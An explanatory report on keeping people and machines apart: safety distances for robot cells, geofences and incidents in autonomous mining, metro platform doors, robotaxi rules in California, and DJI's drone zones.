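People can also crawl under a detection field. DGUV's institute asked 43 school students, all aged 14 or over, to crawl under an invisible one. With a gap of 300 mm, which the 2010 edition of the standard allowed, 41 succeeded. At 250 mm, 30 out of 41 did, and at 200 mm only one did. The age matters because the standard covers people aged 14 and over, and the smallest of them are the hardest to keep out.

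The new edition sets 200 mm as the normal maximum height for the bottom of a field that detects whole-body access, and allows 300 mm only if a risk assessment supports it. Erdorf adds that the beams of a light grid may now be no more than 400 mm apart. The top beam still has to be 900 mm up to stop people climbing over, which leaves 700 mm between it and a bottom beam at 200 mm. That gap needs a third beam, so the two-beam grids that some plants used at entrances no longer comply.

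Safety distances calculated this way do not protect against a casting that flies out of the gripper. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes thrown material from its scope, along with heat, radiation and the failure of mechanical parts. A plant that replaces mesh with a light curtain needs separate protection against anything the mesh was catching.

### When the robot moves towards the person

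The formula for a light curtain gives its distance from a fixed hazard zone. In speed and separation monitoring, the system instead tracks the gap between a person and a moving robot arm, so it must also account for the distance the arm travels while stopping. The robot slows down or stops as the gap closes, and may speed up again once the person has left.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016:

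*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

Here *S*<sub>p</sub> is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. For example, a person might approach at 1.6 m per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to brake.

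| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*<sub>h</sub> | The person's movement during reaction and braking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| *S*<sub>r</sub> | The robot's movement before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| *S*<sub>s</sub> | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Part of 0.30 m |
| *Z*<sub>d</sub> | Uncertainty about the person's position | Part of 0.30 m |
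| *Z*<sub>r</sub> | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Part of 0.30 m |
| *S*<sub>p</sub> | Required separation | 1.19 m |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person's own movement. A better robot brake shortens both the robot's travel and the time the person has to approach.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 gives the same result with a different calculation. For a moving hazard, Pilz adds a term *S*<sub>M</sub> to the ordinary distance formula. This term is the distance the machine would cover at its starting speed over the whole stopping time, minus the distance saved by braking, plus an amount for any acceleration before the controls respond. In the example, the robot would cover 0.40 m without braking, and steady braking saves 0.15 m. If the robot doesn't accelerate first, *S*<sub>M</sub> is 0.25 m, which is the sum of *S*<sub>r</sub> and *S*<sub>s</sub>.

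The required separation falls sharply as the robot slows down. If it brakes equally hard, the same robot needs 2.22 m at 2.0 m per second but only about 0.79 m at 0.5 m per second. The system can therefore let the robot run fast when nobody is near and slow it as someone approaches, instead of stopping it at one fixed boundary.

The result is only as accurate as the speed assumed for the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), a study of robot arms working alongside people, assumed 0.8 m per second because space was limited. With a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, the person could move 0.184 m before the robot stops. Ordinary walking speed would double that distance. A lower speed may be reasonable for someone seated at a bench, but a designer who uses it has to make sure that nobody can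 walk up to the robot.

Cautious assumptions can also make a robot stop unnecessarily. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, criticise standard systems for doing this by treating a person's speed as constant. Their alternative also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur during a worst-case stop. They tested two versions in simulation and on a real robot arm. One had a mean path error 63% lower than the other, which made excessive movements to avoid people.

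When an arm moves around people in this way, their safety no longer depends only on environmental controls. The arm may keep production going better than one that a scanner only slows or stops, but an error in choosing its path can now hurt someone.

### Limiting the force of contact

Another method, which OSHA calls power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but limits the force of contact. The robot may be too light and slow to hurt anyone, or sensors in its joints may detect contact and stop it. Before the robot goes into use, the installer works out which parts of a person's body it could touch and measures the force and pressure there. The limits are meant to prevent pain, and contact with sensitive areas such as the face and throat is not acceptable.

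Force limiting caps speed just as separation monitoring does, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) points out, but for another reason. The cap keeps the energy of a collision below a threshold. If we treat the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*, pressing it until the force reaches a limit *F* stores energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives the highest permissible speed:

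*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

The mass *m* combines the moving masses of the robot, *m*<sub>r</sub>, and the body part, *m*<sub>h</sub>, so that 1/*m* = 1/*m*<sub>r</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>h</sub>. Suppose, for illustration, a force limit of 150 N, a stiffness of 30,000 N per metre and a body mass of 40 kg. A small arm with a moving mass of 10 kg could travel at about 0.31 m per second. A large arm with a moving mass of 200 kg, as our casting arm might have, could travel at 0.15 m per second, which is slower than it is allowed to move while a programmer is teaching it.

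A person with their back to a wall can't move away with the blow, so the robot's whole mass counts, and the permissible speed of the large arm falls to 0.06 m per second. OSHA therefore treats being trapped as a separate kind of contact from a passing knock, with its own limits.

Force limiting suits light work where people need to be within reach. It makes little sense for moving castings, where the arm must be strong and preferably fast. Many installations combine the two methods, so the robot runs fast while nobody is near and slows when someone approaches to a speed at which a collision would be tolerable.

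Even a weak arm can be dangerous if it holds something sharp or hot. OSHA notes that robots able to lift only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications. The arm's maker can't promise that every use will be safe, because somebody else chooses the tool.

### The new robot standard, and the law

This thinking is behind a change of wording in the robot standard ISO 10218. A 2016 specification was titled *Collaborative robots*, which suggested that working safely with people was a property of the arm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates that specification's content and defines a "collaborative application" instead. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and describes this content as now part of the standard's binding requirements, which a firm must meet before it can claim to meet the standard.

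A second change is that the requirements for safety functions are now explicit, where readers previously had to infer them, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). A safety function is something the control system does to reduce risk, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens or keeping it below a set speed. Explicit requirements are useful because the 1.19 m distance from the separation formula is safe only if the robot never exceeds 1.0 m per second. OSHA says a safety function should monitor any speed that safety relies on.

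Robots also now fall into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* mentions a test of the maximum force that a Class I arm can exert. Designers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and the standard covers cybersecurity where it affects physical safety. Someone who raised a robot's speed limit over the network would make the distance to its scanner too short without touching the scanner. OSHA describes a simple way to detect such a change, by comparing a checksum (a short code calculated from the safety settings) with the one recorded at the last inspection.

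The United States adopts international standards separately. In February 2025, The Robot Report expected new national versions in the United States and Canada later that year. OSHA's manual for inspectors still relies on the 2012 American standard, which adopted the 2011 international text. For sensor distances, SICK refers American designers to ANSI B11.19, which its publishers reaffirmed in December 2024, when the United States had not yet adopted the new ISO formula.

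Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, a maker who follows an officially listed standard can presume that its machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. The new ISO 13855 was not yet listed in August 2025, according to Erdorf, but he advised makers to apply it at once because the law also requires them to keep up with the state of the art. Erdorf works for a company that sells the sensors, but his reading of the law is reasonable. Old machines do not automatically become illegal, but their operators have to review the risks regularly and adapt the safeguards where necessary.

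From January 2027 the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, replaces the directive. Makers will still have to assess a machine's risks and reduce them in the usual order, starting with safer design. They must document this before selling the machine. Guards and sensors must be hard to defeat and far enough from the danger. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including its software, and so creates new hazards or greater risks can take on the maker's duties. A plant that wants to replace a fence with a scanner should therefore check first whether it would take on those duties. The regulation also requires stricter checks for some safety functions that rely on machine learning.

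### Fence or sensor?

A floor scanner can take up more space than a fence. Suppose the casting arm can reach 2 m in every direction and a fence can stand half a metre beyond that. The fenced circle covers about 20 square metres. If a scanner needs 2 m of stopping distance beyond the arm's reach, it must protect a circle of about 50 square metres. When the arm is idle, people can use the outer part of that circle and forklifts can cross it, but nobody can work there without slowing or stopping production.

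A sensor saves the most time over a gate where people have to enter often. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers three ways of fitting the same fasteners to an aircraft fuselage: a fenced robot, fixed sensors, and a robot with a protective space that moves with it. Some of the fasteners are hard to reach, so it helps to have people and robots work on the same fuselage. In the casting cell, by contrast, people enter mainly to clear jams, and opening a gate a few times a day takes little time.

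A fence can also be cheap, as the New Zealand shredder case showed. A sensor costs more than its purchase price, because every unnecessary stop loses production and every change to the protected area needs a new safety assessment. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.

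Bajrami and colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute in Stuttgart tried to reduce this lost time. A large field around a robot lets the arm move fast, but people passing by keep triggering stops. A small field causes fewer stops, but the arm has to move more slowly unless it can brake harder, which a heavy load may prevent. Either can waste time, and the best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is new.

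Researchers put a camera in two working robot cells and recorded where people went over several shifts. They then replayed those movements against different sizes of scanner field, counting the stops each size would have caused and adding the time lost to slower movement. For one cell, they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. The camera had no control over the robot, and a safety engineer had to approve any change, so a tracking mistake could lead to a bad recommendation but could not by itself disable the scanner.

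Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the trial. This is weak evidence for smaller fields, because the companies were reluctant to alter safety arrangements that had already passed inspection, and two cells without a comparison group can't show what caused the rise. The reluctance may be the more useful finding. The researchers could find no other companies willing to take part, and in the German survey only 32% of respondents thought it worthwhile to reassess an existing cell using such data.

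A hole in a fence or a missing panel is easy to see, but a scanner that is now too close because the robot's brakes have worn looks the same as it did when it passed inspection. A scanner covering the whole floor can detect someone still inside when the gate shuts, which a fence can't do. OSHA allows a robot to restart automatically after a monitored stop only if sensors confirm that everyone has left.

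The edge of a sensor's field is usually invisible too, which affects how people behave around it. In DGUV's virtual assembly cell, a rounded field caused fewer accidental stops than a box-shaped one, partly because people kept catching the box's corners. Lines on the floor did not help much, since participants could not work out where the edge was at shoulder height. An outer warning zone worked better. Participants also varied widely. Some kept well clear of the field, while others would accept setting off the sensor if it didn't slow their work much. DGUV worries that frequent unwanted stops give workers a reason to bypass the device.

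For the casting arm, a fence is fairly clearly the better choice. The arm is heavy, people rarely need to go near it, and mesh stops both a running worker and a dropped casting. A light curtain might still make sense at the conveyor opening. Sensors or limited force make much more sense at an assembly station where someone hands parts to a small robot all day, because a fence there would mostly get in the way.

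Some warehouses give workers vests that mobile robots can detect, so the robots slow down when a worker comes near. A vest gives the robot earlier warning, which leaves more room to stop, and it works even if shelves hide the worker from a camera, as long as the signal gets through. But a visitor without a vest still depends on the robot's other sensors, or on a rule that keeps visitors out of the area.

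## Operating areas in mines, on railways and on roads

Driverless haul trucks in mines may not leave a mapped operating area, and people and other vehicles may enter it only under set conditions. Mines rely on these rules because a fence around everything a truck could reach would enclose the whole mine, including the people who work there.

The mesh around the casting arm is a single barrier that keeps the arm in and people out. In an operating area, separate measures usually do these two jobs. Software keeps the truck inside the area, while gates, signs, permits and training keep people out, so one can fail while the other still works.

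An operating area is easy to confuse with a geofence or an operational design domain. A geofence is a boundary defined by coordinates and enforced by software, with no physical barrier. It can hold back a truck programmed to follow it, but a person can walk across it without noticing. An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a maker designed a vehicle, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. It is confused with an operating area because it often includes a geographic limit, but a driverless taxi in thick fog may be outside its design domain while still inside its operating area.

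*Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), the NSW Resources Regulator's guideline for mines in New South Wales, defines an autonomous operating zone as a "designated area in which machines are authorised to operate in autonomous mode". This definition, taken from the international standard ISO 17757, covers only where machines may operate autonomously. The guideline lists controls on leaving the zone and on entering it as separate items for a mine's risk assessment.

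### People inside the zone

People still work around driverless trucks, inspecting and repairing machines, maintaining the roads, and driving service vehicles and water carts. The NSW Resources Regulator tells mine operators to assume that an encounter between a truck and a person could be fatal, and that one involving a group could kill several people.

Entry is easiest to control underground, because a tunnel has walls and few entrances. An underground mine with access control is therefore close to a very large robot cell. De Beers had automated trucks at its Finch diamond mine in South Africa by 2006, with an access control system that kept unauthorized people out of the production area, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a 2023 review by Haight and Burgess-Limerick funded by the US workplace-safety research agency NIOSH.

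Driverless and manned vehicles are harder to separate in an open pit, because they often share the roads. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum advises mines to control the entry points, protect and signpost the perimeter, and consider separate roads for light vehicles. Emergency crews need a briefing before they enter and may need an escort. The mine should also be able to isolate all or part of the area and shut the machines down.

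These measures are guidance, and a mine can comply with the law in another way that is at least as safe. The code is also fairly old for a fast-growing industry. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a count of 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The state's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that his agency was reviewing the code to reflect changes in technology and the law.

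Where manned vehicles do enter, electronic systems help keep them and driverless trucks apart, as a fence would. Each manned vehicle broadcasts its position, and the control system sets a boundary around it that the trucks must stay outside. A screen in the manned vehicle shows each truck's position and the stretch of road it has permission to use next. If the manned vehicle enters that stretch, the truck brakes.

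This warns the driver and can stop the truck, but it doesn't keep the two apart. The NSW Resources Regulator (2025) lists mine layout and the separation of people from vehicles, along with collision avoidance, among its critical controls against collisions. A mine that relied only on electronics would lack the controls that still work when the electronics fail.

### Geofences that change

Unlike a steel fence, a geofence can be redrawn in seconds with software. *Controlling interactions with other systems* (Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, 2021), guidance published by the University of York, describes four kinds of geofence. Javed and colleagues tried them out in a simulated quarry, using Volvo Construction Equipment's simulators.

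| Kind of geofence | How it behaves | Example in the quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Stays in one place | A loading point that admits one driverless hauler at a time |
| Dynamic | Moves, or appears when a hazard does | A capsule-shaped zone around a moving hauler |
| Periodic | Applies only at certain times | A halt to driverless work during a site visit |
| Conditional | Depends on the circumstances | A hauler may join a convoy only if its speed matches |

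The loading point shows how a static geofence controls entry by machines. One hauler stands inside while a wheel loader fills it. A second hauler reaches the entrance, triggers a sensor and requests permission to enter from a central server, which commands it to queue. Once the first hauler is full, the server commands it to leave and admits the second, and a third moves up to the head of the queue.

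Dynamic geofences deal with hazards that nobody could map in advance. In one simulated failure, a hauler's brakes fail and it approaches the loading zone too fast. It cannot obey an order to stop, so the server blocks travel nearby and orders the other haulers, including stationary ones, to drive away. Workers on foot don't receive this order unless they have been given an alarm or phone alerts.

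The capsule around a hauler has a yellow outer range, where an obstacle makes the hauler slow down or stop, and a red inner range equal to the hauler's emergency stopping distance. The red range works like the separation distance in a robot cell, but it moves with the hauler. Like that distance, it is too short if the machine takes longer to stop than expected, as a hauler does on a wet road, unless the software allows for it.

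The quarry work shows that engineers can express many different site rules as geofences and check in simulation that they don't conflict. It doesn't show whether geofences reduce injuries. Simulated haulers also report their positions as accurately as the programmer wants, but real ones depend on satellite positioning, which can be inaccurate, so the quarry design adds site cameras.

### When the link is lost

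Driverless trucks receive their routes and permissions by radio, so the mine operator has to decide what they do if the link fails. Javed and colleagues use static geofences as a backup. A truck that loses contact with the server or receives a wrong route must still stay inside its permitted area. For this to work, the truck has to store the boundary on board and determine its own position without the server.

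The simplest response is to stop. Under Western Australia's code, systems should fail to a safe state, and a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a manned one even when communications fail. But a stationary truck is not necessarily safe to approach, as a near miss involving two operators showed (WorkSafe Western Australia, *Significant Incident Report No. 286*, 2021).

Two driverless trucks at a mine stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Staff believed the trucks had lost contact and could not restart by themselves, so the mine sent two operators to board them and drive them away. But the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system had projected a "safety bubble" that held the trucks back.

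Staff then deactivated the vehicles that had lost contact. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous command. Each operator was close to a truck when its horn sounded twice to signal that it was about to move forward. One climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

This sequence did not require a truck to malfunction. The trucks should have been in "suspended" mode before anyone approached, but they were in "exception" mode, in which they may resume. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not notice them. The trucks did not detect anyone about to board. The regulator also blamed staff's ability to override functions designed as critical safety controls, and suggested that earlier communication problems might have made people less alert to the danger.

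Lockout guards against the equivalent mistake in the casting cell. The regulator asked mines for a similar safeguard, a safe state that people can recognize in the field and must confirm before approaching a truck. It also asked them to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, which would be better still because nobody would have to walk up to one.

A collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019 also followed a break in communications. According to a press account quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When coverage returned, its laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still at first, but then it reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reply that there was clearly some kind of communications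 error, and that the truck could have hit an occupied vehicle. In both incidents, the trucks stopped as intended when communications failed, but became dangerous when they started moving again.

### When the map and the ground disagree

A geofence or planned route exists in the control system, so people on the ground can respond to it only if they are informed of it. Lack of this information caused a collision in August 2014 at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, which the regulator, WorkSafe Western Australia, described in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

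During a night shift, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to park under an excavator's bucket. The control system contained the intersection and the loop, but nobody had signposted or marked the intersection on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that could show the truck's path, but did not realize where the truck was going until it turned. The driver tried to get out of the way, but the vehicles collided and the driver suffered minor injuries.

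The truck detected the water cart but was traveling at about 40 km/h, or 11 m per second, too fast to stop in time. If, for illustration, it took one second to react and then braked at 2 m/s², it would need about 42 m to stop, and the cart would also be covering part of that distance. Detection alone could not replace a sign telling the cart's driver that trucks turned there.

The 2015 code lists the risk that an intersection in the software is not reproduced on the ground as one that mines should consider. The markings on the ground can also be correct while the software is wrong. In May 2018, a driverless drill rig at a Western Australian mine crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. It was still inside its geofence, because somebody had entered the new boundary wrongly. Workers saw the rig coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 m from a manned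 drill.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents involving automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021. Haul trucks accounted for 53 of them. In the most common type, a manned vehicle crossed into the path that a driverless truck had permission to use. There were 18 such cases, and seven ended in a collision.

In most of these cases the driver was allowed to be in the area, so stricter entry control would not have helped much. Several drivers misread the screen meant to help them. One was looking at the screen, which was between the front seats and outside his normal field of view, when his vehicle crossed a truck's path. Another, driving a water cart, judged from the screen that there was enough room to pass, and a truck hit the cart.

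A more worrying incident occurred in January 2018, when a light vehicle went through an intersection less than 10 m from a turning truck. The truck had braked for the vehicle, but the driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that he trusted the truck to stop. Their guess is plausible, and it points to a drawback of good collision avoidance, since drivers have less reason to keep clear of trucks that brake reliably.

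Braking can also fail. In ten incidents, trucks lost traction on roads that were wet from rain or had just been sprayed by a water cart, and in two of these a truck hit another driverless truck. The trucks had a correct map and permission to be where they were, but the way they were driving no longer suited the surface. A tighter boundary would not have addressed this, but a limit on weather or road conditions, which belongs in a design domain, would have.

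The database can't show whether driverless trucks are more dangerous than manned ones, because it records incidents but not the hours or distances driven. Driverless trucks may prevent some injuries that collision counts don't cover. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and a tire exploded, damaging the empty cab.

### Railways: the track as an operating area

Rails keep a train within its operating area, so almost all the difficulty is in keeping people off the track. Western Australia's mining code excludes trains because they move on fixed infrastructure. Rio Tinto's driverless ore train made its first delivery in 2018, traveling 280 km from mine to port. A barrier along the whole of such a line would be expensive and would protect few people, whereas a metro line is much shorter and thousands of passengers stand within a step of the track.

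A metro driver watches the track ahead and checks the platform edge before leaving, so a driverless line needs another way to do both. Platform screen doors separate the platform from the track and work much like the interlocked gate of a robot cell. They open when a train has stopped in the right place, and the train may leave only after they have shut.

The alternative to platform doors is intrusion detection, in which sensors along the track stop the trains if a person or a large object gets onto it. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which has run without drivers since the 1980s, uses this method at platforms without doors. Intrusion detection is easier than doors to add to an old station, because the platform may be curved or too weak to carry doors, and different trains may have their doors in different places.

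Detecting a person on the track prevents a collision only if the train has time to brake. A train traveling at 60 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 17 seconds and 139 m to stop. Sensors can therefore save someone who falls onto the track well before a train arrives, but neither sensors nor a driver can save someone who falls just in front of it. Platform doors prevent both kinds of accident, provided they are high enough and nobody gets trapped between them and the train.

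The effect of platform screen doors is clearest for suicides, which are a severe test of a barrier because the person is trying to get past it. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides in South Korea* (Chung, Kang and colleagues, 2016) analyzed monthly records from 121 stations in the Seoul area from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that installing doors cut suicides by 89% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Full-height doors eliminated these deaths, while half-height doors, which a person can climb over, were less effective.

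Seoul added platform doors to lines whose trains kept their drivers, so automation does not explain the fall in deaths. The study therefore does not show what happens when a line removes its drivers. Comparing an old line with a new driverless line that also has platform doors would not separate the effect of removing drivers from the effect of adding doors. The Seoul figures also do not show whether some people died in another way or somewhere else.

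A full-height barrier is useful on a driverless line because it works without anyone watching the platform. Its remaining weak points are where it ends, such as at tunnel mouths, on open track and in the gap between the doors and the train.

### Robotaxis: an area the operator does not control

A company that runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis, can apply the first rule of an operating area by deciding where its cars go. It can do very little to apply the second, because it has almost no say over who else uses the street. No city has cleared its ordinary streets for robotaxis in the way Robbins's envelope would require.

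In California, a company specifies the design domain in which it wants to operate, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates whether its vehicles can do so safely. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules for this on 28 April. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

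This staged approach is the middle option missing from Robbins's argument. Its weakness is that experience on one set of streets may not carry over to others. Fifty thousand miles is also far too little to measure how often the cars kill people. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving, so even a much more dangerous car would probably complete the test without killing anyone.

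The new rules also allow the DMV to shrink a company's operating area when public safety requires it. For the same reason, the DMV can limit the company's fleet size, its vehicles' speeds or the weather in which they operate, but those limits don't change the area's boundaries.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, driverless heavy trucks may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and charging stations. The department wanted to keep the trucks away from complicated surroundings such as school zones and residential streets. It first proposed that companies submit every route, but dropped this after companies objected that the lists would be a burden to maintain. The final rule describes a type of road and leaves companies to work out which roads qualify. This approach is easier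 to keep up to date, but residents can't look up whether a truck may use their street.

None of these limits keeps a child or a cyclist out of a robotaxi's path. Closing a street to the public would, but it would remove most of the reason to run a taxi there. Objects are just as hard to exclude, because somebody can park a van or close a gate minutes after the company last mapped the street. The choice of area affects how often a car encounters people and obstacles, and how fast it is going at the time. Beyond that, safety depends on the car detecting what is in front of it and responding well.

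### Gates and chains

A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo shows that vehicles can also collide with fixed objects. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 1,212 vehicles that had collided, or could collide, with chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 and cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told it about nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16 collisions.

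A chain across a driveway is an environmental control meant to keep vehicles out, and it works on human drivers because they see it and understand what it means. A thin chain would give little physical protection to a person standing behind it. The report says that the fault lay in how the software detected these objects or responded to them, but doesn't give a more detailed cause. In either case, the barrier did not reliably stop a driverless car before contact.

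Waymo addressed the problem by updating the cars' software. It released the update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December, more than four months before it decided on the formal recall. It could hardly have changed the surroundings instead, because the gates belonged to other people and nobody could have replaced all of them with something easier to detect. Waymo says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but the report does not give collision rates from before and after it.

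Mapping every gate would only partly help, because a gate that is open when the company maps the street may be shut when a passenger arrives. A mine operator could require staff to report every new barrier before a truck used the road, but the unmarked intersection at Jimblebar shows that mines can fail at this kind of coordination too.

### Ordering vehicles out of an emergency

Firefighters need to keep vehicles away from a burning building at short notice. They can wave down a human driver, but a driverless car may not recognize the gesture. A 2024 California law therefore lets emergency officials order a company's driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message".

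Under the law, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (available from FindLaw), the message can identify the area by an address, an intersection or coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will initially last. An official can extend the restriction. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the direction, and clearing the area can take longer. A car traveling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could enter the area after the official sent the message and before the company had to pass it on. It would then need more time to leave, and a fire engine or a hose across the road could block its way.

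The statute requires the company to issue a direction to its fleet. So does the DMV's final definition of an "avoidance area", which the department rewrote after commenters complained that the draft went beyond the statute. The DMV's announcement is stricter. According to the announcement, vehicles already inside must exit, no more may enter, and a company whose vehicles violate the restriction may face limits on its permit or suspension. A fire chief could reasonably treat the message as a request that takes effect over several minutes, and keep people out of the path of approaching cars in the meantime.

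The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. They also require a telephone line that connects officials to a human operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or move it as directed. The call may be more useful than the geofence when a single car is blocking a fire station.

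The geofencing rule uses an emergency message to remove machines from an area that people need, whereas a mine's entry control admits people to the machines' area under set conditions. The message does not affect other traffic, so firefighters still need cones and police. It also depends on the official sending it and on the company's systems, the radio link and the car all working, when a fire or an earthquake may have damaged the network.

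### Drones: from a lock to a warning

An airport can fence its runways but not the air above them. The drone maker DJI used to address this with software on its drones that stopped them from taking off in or entering certain restricted zones unless the pilot had unlocked the zone. In January 2025 the company replaced these locks in the United States with warnings, which a pilot can dismiss before flying on.

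The zones on the map may look much the same, but the measure has changed from a safeguard to information, which ranks lower in the order of protective measures. Under the definition used for mines, a zone that only produces a warning is no longer a geofence, because the software does not enforce it. The change also shows that the manufacturer controls such a boundary. An airport that relied on the lock depended on the manufacturer, which could remove it through a software update without changing anything at the airport.

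DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for a flight, and that the authorities now have better tools for enforcing the rules, such as Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position. The lock also interfered with some authorized flights, and it never restrained home-built drones or those from other makers. But Remote ID mainly helps the police find pilots who have already broken the rules, whereas the lock stopped careless pilots beforehand.

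The change's effect on safety is harder to determine. DJI said that a similar change in Europe a year earlier had produced no evidence of increased risk, but the company was judging its own decision. On 9 January 2025, four days before DJI announced the American change, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and damaged its wing, so the change could not have caused that collision. Counts of drone sightings near airports would be weak evidence either way, because they include other makers' drones and objects that witnesses mistook for drones.

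The lock would probably have mattered most for pilots who did not know they were in a restricted zone. A clear warning may be enough for many of them, but it will not stop a pilot who has decided that the rule is silly or that nobody will notice. The people in the aircraft cannot protect themselves from that decision.

### What takes over when entry is open

As control over entry weakens, people depend more on the machine or its operator making good decisions.

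| Place | What keeps the machine in | What keeps people out | What protects someone in its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cell | Pedestal and mechanical stops | Mesh and an interlocked gate | The gate should already have stopped the arm |
| Metro with platform doors | Rails | Full-height doors | Braking, if there is time |
| Open-pit mine | Software | Permits, signs and training | Position signals, sensors and the driver's care |
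| Robotaxi area | Software | Almost nothing | The car's driving |
| Drone with warnings only | The pilot's choice | Almost nothing | The pilot's care |

A weaker boundary does not necessarily lead to more injuries, but the machine itself has to compensate through lower weight, lower speed or better perception. A robotaxi is far lighter than a haul truck, and its maker designs it to expect pedestrians everywhere. A small drone can do little damage to a building, though it can damage an aircraft. In each case, somebody has to show that the compensation is enough.

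The mine is an intermediate case. Its entry rules keep out most people, so the trucks meet few pedestrians, but those allowed in rely on screens, safety bubbles and the trucks' brakes. Unlike a metro passenger behind a full-height door, the water cart driver at Jimblebar needed to know what the autonomous vehicle near him was about to do. He was already inside the mine's autonomous area, so its boundary could not protect him.

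## Rearranging the surroundings to reduce side effects

A machine can do damage even when it stays within its permitted area and does what its owner asked. For example, a household robot that pushes a box across the living room may dirty a rug on the way. The owner could put a barrier around the rug to make the robot take another route, or cover the rug with a protective sheet so that the robot can take the same route without dirtying it.

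The barrier blocks the robot, as a fence does, while the sheet reduces the damage the robot does when it behaves as usual. The sheet is an example of environment shaping, which means changing a machine's surroundings so that it does less harm while pursuing the same goal. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give a formal method for choosing such changes. They also count barriers as shaping, but show that changes that don't alter the robot's behavior have extra advantages.

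A negative side effect is an unwanted result of a robot's actions that its model of the world leaves out. For example, a model may include everything the robot needs to push a box but leave out the rug it might push the box across. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that such gaps are inevitable because every technique for modeling a complex real place has practical limits.

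Correcting the robot instead may not be practical. A robot whose model doesn't include floor surfaces may be unable to learn to avoid rugs, and a large change to its software may mean taking it out of service and testing it again. If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot has no route around it.

### Skylights, corridors and other precedents

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein cite an Amazon sorting center near Denver as evidence that small changes to a building can help robots. Simon's 2019 report for WIRED describes hundreds of wheeled robots there carrying packages to chutes in the floor. Amazon covered the skylights because glare might interfere with the robots' sensors. It also made the air-conditioning units blow sideways because a downward gust could blow a light package off a robot.

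Both changes helped the robots do their own job, so they are closer to Floridi's enveloping than to the sheet on the rug. Amazon had a commercial reason to make them, but it would have less reason to rearrange a building to protect something that didn't affect its deliveries.

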